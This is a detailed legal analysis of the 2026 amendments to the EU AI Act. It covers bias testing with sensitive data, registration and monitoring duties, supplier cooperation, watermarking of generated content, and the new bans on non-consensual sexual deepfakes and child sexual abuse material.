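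The GDPR generally forbids processing some of the data that would reveal bias. Article 9(1) covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and trade union membership (reprinted in Council of European Dentists, 2026). It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can test for bias against women or older people under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

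The ban has exceptions, including explicit consent. But consent must be freely given, and a job applicant may well fear that refusing will count against them. *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), by the legal scholars Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, concludes that in many circumstances the GDPR prohibits organisations from using sensitive data to test AI for discrimination.

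### Who may use the data, and for which biases?

| | 2024 text (Article 10(5)) | Proposal (Article 4a) | Final law (Article 4a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | If strictly necessary | If necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Not covered | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |
| Providers and deployers of other systems and models | Not covered | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |
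| Does the permission create a duty to test for those it adds? | Not applicable | Unclear | No |

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, but no one else, to look for bias in their data and deal with it. They can rely on Article 4a to carry out this duty. The duty has been postponed, but Article 4a already applies, so a provider of CV-sorting software can start testing well before December 2027. The old Article 10(5) never took effect because the amendments deleted it six days before it was due to apply on 2 August 2026.

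Everyone else may use the data only to look for biases that are likely to do one of the following:

- affect people's health or safety
- have a negative impact on fundamental rights
- lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits

The article adds "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes a feedback loop. If the city's tool rejects a trader this year, the trader will still have no licence history next year, and the tool will mark them down for it again.

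These categories are broad, but they would probably not cover a music service checking whether its recommendations suit Catholics less well than Protestants.

The Act does not define "strictly necessary", but the term presumably limits both the traits a company may examine and the number of people whose data it may use. The city in the example has a reason to ask about ethnicity, but it would need a separate reason to ask about health. But too little data would be useless. Even if the tool's true error rate were 5% for both the minority and the majority, it would wrongly reject two or more of ten qualified minority applicants about 9% of the time. A sample of 200 can settle the question, which helps justify asking for that many.

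### The six conditions, applied to the licence tool

The city first has to get the data, because Article 4a lets it process information on ethnicity but does not require applicants to provide it. The city could send past applicants a voluntary questionnaire, although those who reply may not be typical. It could also guess ethnicity from surnames, which is less accurate and would probably still count as processing sensitive data.

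**Other data must be inadequate.** The city has to consider whether synthetic or anonymised data would work. It could, for example, invent pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. That would show whether the tool reacts to names, but not whether it disadvantages real applicants because they lack an earlier licence. If the city suspects the second problem, it has a good case for using real data.

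The city must set technical limits on re-using the data and protect it with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation. For example, it could replace names with codes and keep the answers in a separate file that the licensing software cannot open.

**Only authorised people may access the data.** They must be bound by confidentiality, and the city must control and document their access. Two analysts might be enough. The officials who decide on licences should not have access, because it would let them look up an applicant's ethnicity.

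**Other parties may not receive or access the data.** If the city bought the tool, the vendor therefore has to repair it without seeing the data. The city can still tell the vendor that the error rates are 5% and 20%, since those figures do not identify anyone. The vendor can then change how the tool treats earlier licences and return a new version for the city to test. It is less clear whether the city could bring in an outside auditor. Under the GDPR, a contractor that processes data on the city's instructions is not a "third party", but Article 4a refers to "other parties", which the Act does not define.

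**The city must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.** The article does not specify how small the remaining gap between groups must be for the bias to count as corrected. If the new version wrongly rejects 5% of one group and 6% of the other, the city will have to decide whether that is close enough. If the vendor updates the tool a year later, the city may need to collect the data again.

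The GDPR already requires organisations to keep records of how they process personal data. Here the city must also explain why using the sensitive data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked. It could sensibly start with a paragraph on the invented applications and what they would have missed.

The amendments include no simplified version of these conditions for SMEs or small mid-caps.

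### What the GDPR still requires

Article 4a relies on an existing exception in Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, which allows organisations to process sensitive data for reasons of "substantial public interest" if an EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards. According to the recitals to the amendments, finding and correcting bias is such an interest because it protects people from discrimination. Article 4a provides the required law and safeguards. Parallel provisions cover the EU's own institutions and the police, who have separate data protection rules.

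This lifts the ban on using sensitive data, but the rest of the GDPR still applies. The city also needs a legal ground under Article 6, which for a public body is usually carrying out a public task. It must tell people what it is doing with their data and respect their rights, such as the right to see it. If it processes sensitive data on a large scale, it must first assess the risks to the people concerned.

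A company that relies on Article 4a without meeting its conditions risks breaking the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data. The maximum fine for this is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act's lower maximums for SMEs and small mid-caps do not apply to GDPR fines.

### How the wording changed

The drafting history mostly concerns the word "strictly". The 2024 text included it for high-risk systems, but the Commission's proposal dropped it even for those. For everyone else, the draft provided that the permission "may apply" where "necessary and proportionate". The Commission presented the change as making it easier to comply with data protection law.

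The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities work together, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, usually read exceptions to the ban strictly. But on 20 January 2026, their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the extension in principle. They accepted that no list of high-risk systems can ever be complete, and that uncorrected bias may put more people at risk than the test would.

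But they wanted a narrower text, and they got most of it:

- They asked for the "strictly necessary" test to apply to everyone. It does.
- They asked lawmakers to limit the permission to the kinds of bias that providers of high-risk systems must look for. The final law spells these out for the newcomers as well.
- They wanted specific examples of systems outside the high-risk category that would justify using sensitive data, because the Commission had given none. The recitals now contain one, the permit tool.
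- They objected that "may apply" left it unclear whether the newcomers would have a duty to test. The final law says they do not.

For systems that are not high-risk, EDPB and EDPS (2026) also wanted to allow sensitive data only where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious". Lawmakers only partly adopted this. The final law requires a likely effect on safety or rights, or likely discrimination, but sets no minimum level of seriousness. A bias that slightly delays some people's fishing permits might qualify. The strict necessity test may not exclude such cases, because using sensitive data can be strictly necessary to find even a bias that hardly matters.

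The two bodies also stressed that data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of this kind of processing. Article 4a does not mention those authorities, but they keep their powers under the GDPR because Article 2(7) of the Act leaves that regulation intact.

The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, already restored strict necessity and contained almost the final wording for those newly covered, including the sentence ruling out a duty to test for bias. One of the few later changes was to the record-keeping condition, where the final law requires companies to explain why using the data was "strictly necessary" rather than just "necessary".

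The Parliament also narrowed the Commission's text. It adopted its position on the whole bill by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an article by Covington lawyers on Inside Privacy, reported that under both institutions' positions the test for systems that are not high-risk would be "necessary and proportionate". The final law instead requires strict necessity for these systems too.

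### Is the exception too wide?

Some critics think the exception should never have been extended beyond high-risk systems. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, called the extension "impermissible" and said it came at the expense of the fundamental right to data protection. It made this criticism in February 2026, when the proposal still had the weaker test.

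Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius had raised similar concerns about the exception in the Commission's original draft of the AI Act. Storing data on people's ethnicity interferes with their privacy even if nothing goes wrong. The data can also leak, and an organisation might use bias testing as a pretext for collecting data it wants for something else. They also pointed out that an organisation allowed to use the data may still not know how to remove the bias.

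In principle, the limits on re-use, access and sharing address the risks that data will leak or that bias correction will be a pretext for other uses. However, a company can start without anyone's approval, and Article 4a does not require it to notify an authority. An authority will probably learn of a misuse only if it asks for the records or somebody complains. The exception now covers so many organisations that data protection authorities can inspect only a small share of them.

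Still, restricting this permission to high-risk systems would have been hard to defend. The Act classifies systems by purpose, and a tool that refuses people a trading licence can harm them as much as some high-risk tools. Without Article 4a, the city in the example might have had to choose between breaking the GDPR and not knowing which groups its tool was rejecting.

### Or too narrow to be useful?

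The opposite worry is that few organisations will use the exception. Most do not hold data on their customers' ethnicity or religion, and many customers will not want to give it to a company that has just turned them down. The exception's conditions also ban sharing the data, which prevents small companies from pooling it to get a large enough sample, and require deleting it, which makes it hard to monitor a system continuously.

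Incentives may matter even more. A company that tests its system and finds a 20% error rate for one group has to act on the result, and the test creates records that could later help a claimant in court. Because Article 4a creates no duty for systems that are not high-risk, a cautious legal department might well advise against testing them.

There are two replies to this, but neither helps much with the licence tool. The first is that discrimination law applies whether or not a company has tested its system, so ignorance is a poor defence if rejected applicants can show a pattern. The licence tool's rejected applicants would struggle to show one because they do not know one another's results. The second is that providers of the riskiest systems will have to look for bias once the high-risk rules apply, but those rules do not cover the licence tool.

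The Council predicted in its February draft that organisations would need the exception less often for systems that are not high-risk, because those systems pose lower risks. The final recitals omit this prediction, but it may still prove correct, if only because many organisations will decide that testing for bias is not worth the effort.

A duty to test every system for bias would have gone too far, because it would have pushed thousands of companies to collect data on religion and sexual orientation for tools that do little harm. Lawmakers could have required tests only for systems used to decide people's access to public services, but none of the three texts does so.

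### The related change in the data omnibus

The separate data omnibus would loosen the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary of the proposals, describes a change to Article 9 that would reduce the limits when an organisation develops or operates AI. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains the reason for the new exception, Article 9(2)(k). Anyone who trains a model on vast quantities of data will unintentionally collect some sensitive information, and on a strict reading of the GDPR that could make large-scale training permanently unlawful.

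The exception in Article 4a is for a developer that seeks out data on ethnicity or religion to test for bias, while the one in the proposed Article 9(2)(k) is mainly for a developer that has collected such data unintentionally. The city therefore does not have to wait for the data omnibus before it tests its licence tool.

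## What changes in registration, monitoring, impact assessments and duties between suppliers?

A provider that exempts its own system from the high-risk rules must still list it in an EU database, but the form now has two fewer fields. The 2026 amendments also replace a compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems with a voluntary one, and let organisations reuse parts of a privacy assessment in the assessment the AI Act requires. Suppliers have more duties under the amendments. If another company turns their product into a high-risk system, they must give that company specific kinds of help or risk a fine.

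| | 2024 text | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of exempt systems | Required | Not required | Required, without two of the nine fields |
| Template for the monitoring plan | Binding, due by 2 February 2026 | Guidance only, no date | Guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | "Complements" the data protection assessment | No change | May refer to that assessment or include parts of it |
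| Help from the original supplier | General duty to cooperate | No change | Same duty, with three kinds of help spelled out |
| EU maximum fine for refusing that help | None | None | €15 million or 3% of turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies |

### How a provider exempts its own system

Much of the software used in Annex III areas such as hiring is harmless. To qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), a system must pose no significant risk and meet at least one of four conditions:

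- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing job applications by reference number.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in past human decisions, for example a teacher whose marks have suddenly become stricter, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating applicants' certificates.

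No authority approves the exemption in advance, but a national authority can ask to see the provider's written assessment. Mistakes are easy to make because "preparatory" is an elastic word. A tool that cuts 400 applications down to 20 also prepares the recruiter's decision, in a sense, but the other 380 applicants have already lost. (That tool would almost certainly fail anyway, because it profiles people.)

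### Which fields disappeared from the form

Under Article 49(2), the provider must register itself and the exempt system in the EU database before putting the system on the market. Most entries are public, but those for police, migration and border control systems go into a closed section. The final law removes two points from Annex VIII, Section B, which lists what the provider must enter:

- Point 7 was a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considered the system not to be high-risk.
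- Point 9 was the list of member states in which the provider had placed the system on the market, put it into service or made it available.

The provider must still enter its contact details and those of any representative, the system's trade name, intended purpose and status (for example, whether it is still on sale), and the condition in Article 6(3) that it relies on. Readers of the database can therefore see that a provider considers its tool "preparatory", but not the provider's reasons.

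Lawmakers did not postpone Article 49. But Article 6(3) does not apply until 2 December 2027, so providers presumably have nothing to register under this heading before then.

### Is registration worth the cost?

The European Commission wanted to abolish registration for exempt systems, arguing that it was a disproportionate burden because these systems pose no significant risk. This argument is circular because it assumes that providers have assessed their systems correctly, which a public register is meant to let others check.

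With a register, a market surveillance authority can look for systems whose stated purpose does not fit the condition the provider relies on to treat them as not high-risk. Competitors, trade unions and rejected applicants can do the same and complain. If the authority finds that a system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into line with the rules, and faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid them. The Commission's draft would have kept the authority's right to ask for the provider's written assessment, but without a register the authority may not know which systems to ask about. In the recitals to the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

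Registration misses providers who ignore Annex III completely, because they leave no entry to check. It reveals only those who accept that their system falls within Annex III and then claim the exemption. The EU has also set no maximum fine for failing to register an exempt system, so the penalty depends on national law.

The cost of registration is tiny. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, estimated it as follows:

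- About 222,750 EU companies with ten or more employees use AI.
- If a third of them also develop it, and 10% of those have high-risk applications, that makes 7,425 companies.
- If at most 20% of these can use the exemption, 1,485 companies have to register.
- Each needs 2.5 hours at €40 an hour, or €100.

The total is €148,500 a year for the whole EU, about 0.05% of the lower estimate of what the full package would save.

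These numbers are rough. The Commission gave no source for the 20%, and its starting figure leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, which probably include many AI start-ups. But even if the real cost were ten times higher, it would be only about €1.5 million a year. Without a register, it would also be hard to count the providers that use the exemption and so to check the 20% figure.

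Shortening the form saves less still. If the two deleted fields, the summary of the provider's reasoning and the list of countries, took half an hour to fill in, the saving is €20 per company, or about €30,000 a year across the EU. The provider has to write down its full reasoning anyway, so it could have produced the summary in a few minutes. Without the summary, outsiders can no longer spot a weak argument by reading the entry. Losing the list of countries may matter more to the authorities, because an inspector in Lisbon can no longer use it to find the exempt systems on sale in Portugal. Dropping the list was odd, given the reasons lawmakers gave for keeping the register.

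### A voluntary template for monitoring

Providers of high-risk systems must keep checking them after the sale. The Act calls this post-market monitoring: collecting and reviewing experience from actual use to notice when something needs correcting. A provider of CV-sorting software might check every three months how often recruiters overrule its rankings and whether older applicants have started to do worse. The provider must set out its approach in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so must exist before the system goes on sale.

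The 2024 version of Article 72(3) required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan, including a list of what the plan must contain, by 2 February 2026. Businesses told the Commission that monitoring practices vary greatly between sectors and that they were worried about uniform conditions. The Commission's draft replaced the template with guidance and set no deadline for it. The Parliament and the Council restored the template but made it voluntary, and the Commission must publish it with the guidance by 2 September 2027. The duties to monitor and to have a plan are unchanged.

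Making the template for monitoring plans voluntary seems reasonable. A company that makes exam-scoring software and one that makes medical devices need to watch for quite different things, and a form that suited both would probably be very long or very vague. But a binding template would have given small providers some certainty that their plans covered the right points. Many will presumably use the voluntary one because they have nothing better, but an authority could still find their plans inadequate.

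Providers of Annex III systems may get the template only three months before the high-risk rules start, when they need a finished plan. Denmark wanted guidance on the high-risk requirements at least six months before those requirements applied, according to the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member states' remarks on a draft.

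### Reusing a data protection assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services. It also applies to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants with AI does not have to do this assessment.

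Many of the same organisations also need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and the two assessments partly overlap. If a city uses AI to decide on housing benefit, for example, both would describe what the system does, whom it affects and what could go wrong.

The 2024 text was rather unclear about this overlap. Where the data protection assessment already met an obligation under Article 27, the fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" it, which a cautious city could have read as a reason to write everything twice. Under the new Article 27(4), the city may refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or include them in the fundamental rights assessment. The same applies to assessments that police forces carry out under their separate data protection rules. Article 27(5) already required the AI Office to produce a questionnaire for deployers, and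 the questionnaire must now leave room for these references and excerpts.

The city still has to cover everything it had to cover before, including how long and how often it will use the system, who will oversee it, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. A data protection assessment may contain little of this. It may deal at length with leaks and retention periods but not with whether the tool wrongly refuses single parents. The change should therefore save some writing, but a city that only pastes in its old assessment will not have complied.

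References to another document could also make the market surveillance authority's work harder. The deployer has to notify the authority of the results, and a reference to a section of the data protection assessment is of little use to an official who doesn't have that section.

### When a customer turns a product into a high-risk system

Article 25 goes against the general direction of the package because it adds to what companies must do. It deals with systems that change hands. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that involves, if it does one of the following:

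- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it has to help the new one.

The 2024 version of Article 25(2) already required the original provider to cooperate closely with the new provider, supply the necessary information and give "reasonably expected technical access". The final law adds that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing. The new provider can now point to this list if the two companies disagree about what is reasonable.

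For example, a software company might sell a text classifier that sorts customers' e-mails into complaints, orders and questions. A recruitment firm might then retrain it on old job applications and sell it to employers as a tool for ranking candidates. Hiring is an Annex III use and ranking candidates involves profiling, so the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply. The recruitment firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must show that a classifier it did not build meets the requirements.

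The recruitment firm first needs documentation on what kinds of text the classifier learned from, in which languages, and how the software company tested it. Information about known failures may matter even more. For example, the software company may have noticed that the classifier is less reliable on text by non-native speakers. When the classifier sorted e-mails, this weakness put a few complaints in the wrong folder. With job applications, it could push immigrants down the ranking, and the recruitment firm might not think to check for this unless told.

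Finally, the recruitment firm needs enough access to test the tool. It might want to run 5,000 sample applications through the original classifier and see the numerical scores behind the labels. The Act does not define "targeted" access, but such access presumably does not include a right to the source code, since Article 25(5) protects the supplier's trade secrets.

If the software company refuses to help, it could face a fine. In 2024, lawmakers left Article 25 off the list of provisions with an EU-wide maximum fine, so each member state would have set its own. The final law adds Article 25(2) and (4) to that list. If the software company is an SME with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine would be €600,000. Article 25 is one of the postponed high-risk rules, so neither the duty nor the fine applies to a tool like this before 2 December 2027.

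### Can the supplier opt out?

A supplier can avoid the duty in Article 25(2) by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 text already had this exception, but described it only as a release from handing over documentation. The new wording also mentions the duty to cooperate, which makes the exception clearer, though the amendments also increase the consequences of refusing.

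Many sellers of general-purpose tools will probably rule out high-risk uses this way, since it takes only a sentence in the terms of use. The recruitment firm would then have to negotiate, find another classifier, or go ahead without help and probably in breach of contract. It could end up worse off than before if the threat of a fine persuades suppliers who would otherwise have helped informally to rule out high-risk uses altogether. But it would at least learn of the restriction before spending a year building on the product.

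A system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's promotional material, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows. If the software company advertises its classifier to recruiters for ranking candidates, banning that use in the small print is unlikely to help, and the company may itself be the provider of a high-risk system.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply parts of it to agree in writing on the information, access and other help the provider needs. The final law adds AI models to the supplies covered, which already included AI systems, tools, services and components. Those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model.

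Paragraph 4 contains no opt-out like the one in paragraph 2. The recruitment firm could therefore argue that the software company owes it a written agreement even though the terms of use rule out high-risk uses. The software company would reply that it never agreed to supply a high-risk system, and the Act does not settle which of them is right.

The new fine also might not cover every supplier. It applies to "providers and operators", and the Act defines an operator as a provider, deployer, importer, distributor, product manufacturer or authorised representative. A company that only labels training data is none of these, so an authority may be able to fine its customer for a missing agreement but not the company itself.

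### Who asked for the addition?

The Commission's draft left Articles 25 and 27 unchanged, so the additions to them entered during the negotiations between the Parliament and the Council. The Commission's list of specific concerns from its consultations does not mention uncooperative suppliers. The companies most likely to benefit are small ones that build on other people's AI and have little bargaining power. The recitals do not explain the additions or attribute them to either institution, so it is hard to tell whether lawmakers expected suppliers to help these companies or simply to forbid high-risk uses.

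## What changes for systems that generate images, audio, video and text?

Since 2 December 2026, nearly all generative AI systems on the EU market have had to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This duty was already in the 2024 text, and the amendments only gave older systems four extra months to comply. The new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material also took effect on 2 December 2026.

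| | 2024 text | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Marking by newer systems | From launch | From launch | From launch |
| Disclosure of deepfakes by deployers | From 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |
| Can the Commission give a code of practice general validity? | Yes | No | No |
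| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

### What providers have to mark

Article 50(2) requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 50 AI Act Transparency obligations for providers and deployers*).

The mark is meant for software, so a person looking at the image may not notice it. An image file can carry digitally signed metadata, a tamper-evident label stored alongside the image, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. An invisible watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive. Because a single technique is rarely enough, the voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content asks providers for several layers of marking (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Text is harder to mark than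 images because a short paragraph has little room for a hidden pattern.

The Commission's final guidelines of 20 July 2026 exempt source code, translations and short outputs from the marking requirement, according to Reed Smith (2026), a law firm. They also exempt some systems that companies use internally, but only if the output is not meant to leave the organisation, the system runs in a controlled environment, and there are safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

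Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose deepfakes in a way people can see or hear. The guidelines interpret "deepfake" broadly enough to include a picture in which AI makes the furniture shop's sofa look better than it is. The shop does not have to disclose anything if it shows its real sofa in front of a generated living room. Deployers must also disclose that a text is AI-generated if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

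### Four more months for older systems

The Commission proposed a six-month grace period for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, as the law firm CMS explained in *Digital omnibus on AI*. The final law shortened it to four months. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the EU say the extra time is meant to let providers adapt "without disrupting the market".

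AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, points out that this transition covers only the marking duty, not the other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The provider of an image generator launched in May 2026 could leave its output unmarked until December, while the provider of one launched in September had to mark every picture from the first day. From 2 August, a news site had to disclose any deepfake it published, whichever generator made it.

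The new Article 111(4) does not specify what happens when a provider updates an older system. Many chatbots and image generators switch to a new model every few months. If a system launched in May got a new model in September, its provider would presumably have argued that it was still the same system. The question lost most of its importance on 2 December, but it could still matter if an authority investigates what a provider did in the autumn.

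Nobody has to mark old material retroactively. Reed Smith reports that the disclosure rule applies to deepfake images, audio and video based on when they were generated, and to text on matters of public interest based on when it was published. An article that a chatbot wrote in July and a website published in September therefore needed a disclosure, unless the exception for human review applied.

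Coverage of the proposal gives 2 February 2027 as the marking deadline. Reed Smith lists the same date as the deadline for a different requirement, that providers implement an interoperable way of detecting watermarks.

### What is a code of practice worth without formal approval?

Article 50 does not specify which watermarks are robust enough or where labels have to appear. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary code meant to fill this gap. Six independent experts wrote it with more than 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society and elsewhere. Section 1 covers marking and detection for providers, and Section 2 covers labels for deployers.

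Under the 2024 text, the Commission could approve such a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure, and so give it "general validity" within the EU. Article 56(6) gave the Commission the same power over codes on general-purpose AI models. The Commission itself proposed giving up both powers, and the final law removes them.

The official reason is that the EU should set uniform conditions only where strictly necessary. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the EU add that these codes don't need formal approval because they have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. This argument is slightly odd, because approval might have given the codes more effect. But the Act never specified what "general validity" would have meant for a company that had not signed a code, so it is hard to tell how much anyone has lost.

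The remaining step is an adequacy assessment, in which the Commission examines whether a company that follows the code would meet its obligations under Article 50(2) and (4). The Commission must take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. If it finds the code adequate, signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance in every member state. If not, the Commission may still adopt binding common rules.

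The Commission and the AI Board each assessed the code of practice on AI-generated content, as the old rules required, and found it adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026). The amendments took effect 18 days later and replaced the two assessments with one. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the single assessment will have the same legal effects as the earlier two.

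Reed Smith note that following an adequate code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and authorities can still investigate a signatory. Signing mainly makes it easier to deal with the authority, which will check whether the company keeps to the code. Authorities may also take the code into account as a mitigating factor when they set a fine.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show by other means that its marking is good enough. The Commission's guidance warns that such companies may get more requests for information and may have to compare their own measures with those in the code. For a small provider, that comparison could easily take more work than signing.

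### Who has signed?

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November, 266 had signed, according to the European Commission (2026), with 103 signatures for Section 1 and 219 for Section 2. Therefore, 56 organisations signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the section for providers.

Meta's signature is the most surprising, because in 2025 it refused to sign the code for general-purpose AI models, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). A year later, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presented the new code as a continuation of labelling work the company had announced in February 2024. Marking is a narrower commitment than following the earlier code's rules on copyright and safety, and Meta was already doing some of it.

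xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter of the 2025 code. It is not on the November list for the new one. Amazon and IBM, which were among the first to sign the 2025 code, are also missing.

The total number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI content carries a mark. Section 1 is also open to companies that sell watermarking tools, and the signatories of Section 2 include many marketing agencies, as well as Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. A few large developers probably produce most of the synthetic images in circulation, so their signatures affect the amount of marked content far more than the others do.

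### How the bans came about

In early 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. An international outcry followed (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026), and X eventually blocked Grok from undressing real people. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators opened formal investigations into sexualised AI images.

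These investigations had to rely on other laws. According to Euronews (2026), EU law had until then treated "nudification" mostly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law specifically prohibited it. A regulator could act against a platform that failed to remove an image, or against the person who published it, but it was much less clear whether anyone could stop a company from offering the tool.

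Spain proposed a new ban in the Council. Other governments were supportive but nervous about the details, according to comments the Council collected in late February. Ireland wanted careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws. Belgium agreed with the aim but did not want it to delay the omnibus. Finland, however, opposed adding any prohibitions because they could complicate the negotiations and push adoption closer to August.

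Finland had a point about the calendar, but the ban does not seem to have been what held up the negotiations.

The Parliament also wanted a ban. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP and one of its two lead negotiators, said he was "proud that this Parliament fought for the ban", according to the European Parliament. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* gives him much of the credit. The Irish government called itself a "strong and determined advocate" of the ban in Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

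### When is a system banned?

The new provisions are Article 5(1)(ba), on intimate depictions without consent, and Article 5(1)(bb), on child sexual abuse material. Almost any image generator could in principle produce such pictures, so a ban on every system capable of it would have covered most of the market. Article 5(1a) therefore limits what providers may not sell or put into service. An authority would have to ask up to three questions:

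1. Is producing this material the system's intended purpose? If so, the system is banned.
2. If it is not, do the system's design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification? If they don't, the system is legal.
3. If they do, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the material and correct misuse? If it lacks them, the system is banned.

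The Act does not define "reproducible". Presumably the term covers a system that produces a nude picture of an actor whenever a user types a certain phrase, but not one that did so once by chance.

The third question has two parts. A provider has to prevent the material, taking into account how people can be expected to misuse the system, and it has to react when it observes misuse or someone reports it. The recitals list measures a provider can take, though it doesn't need all of them. They include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report it.

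According to the same recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. This is less strict than the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. Courts will probably favour the recitals' wording because no filter stops every attempt, but recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot override it.

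### The separate test for users

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing the prohibited material, whether or not the system itself is legal. An advertising agency that bypasses the safeguards of a well-protected image generator to undress a model in a picture has broken the ban, but the generator's provider has not. If the agency uses a poorly protected generator to make pictures of shoes, only the provider has broken the ban. The agency also does not break it if the generator produces prohibited material by accident.

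A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo is not using it professionally and so is not a deployer, so the ban on use does not seem to apply to them. The same is presumably true of most people who used Grok this way. Criminal law may well apply, and the new rules do not change it or the victim's own claims under national law. The AI Act addresses the teenager's conduct only indirectly, through rules meant to keep the tool off the market.

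### What the bans leave out

The ban on intimate depictions has several limits, and most of them concern the picture itself.

The rule covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person. The face, voice or body must look or sound credible, but the scene around it can be absurd. A lifelike nude picture of a politician on the moon is covered, but a crude cartoon of the same politician is not. A nude picture of a person who does not exist is not covered either.

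The picture must also show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The recitals list the intimate parts, including exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and exclude partial nudity that does not reveal them. The ban therefore does not cover a system that generates a picture of a woman in a bikini without her consent.

Consent makes the depiction lawful only if it is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and covers that particular generation or manipulation. Someone who once agreed to pose for a nude photograph has not agreed to let an AI system turn it into a video. Some medical uses are allowed without consent, such as when a doctor has to produce an anatomical image of an unconscious patient.

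Article 5(1b) excludes edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts or change the nature of the sexual activity shown. The ban therefore does not cover brightening an existing intimate photo, changing its background or adding a text heading, even if the heading names the victim. Other laws might cover adding the name.

Article 5(1b) is harder to apply to face swaps. If an app puts a colleague's face on a pornographic video, the video shows as much skin and the same acts as before. A provider could therefore argue that Article 5(1b) exempts the app. An authority would reply that the app has generated a new depiction of the colleague, who did not appear in the original. The authority's reading fits the purpose of the ban much better, but clearer wording would have avoided the argument.

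The ban on child sexual abuse material is stricter. It uses the definition in a 2011 EU directive and applies regardless of consent, even if the child is not identifiable or real. The only exception, which the Act calls a "without right" defence, is for activities that national law permits. Police may need to generate such material to investigate a crime, and developers may need to test whether their system can produce it.

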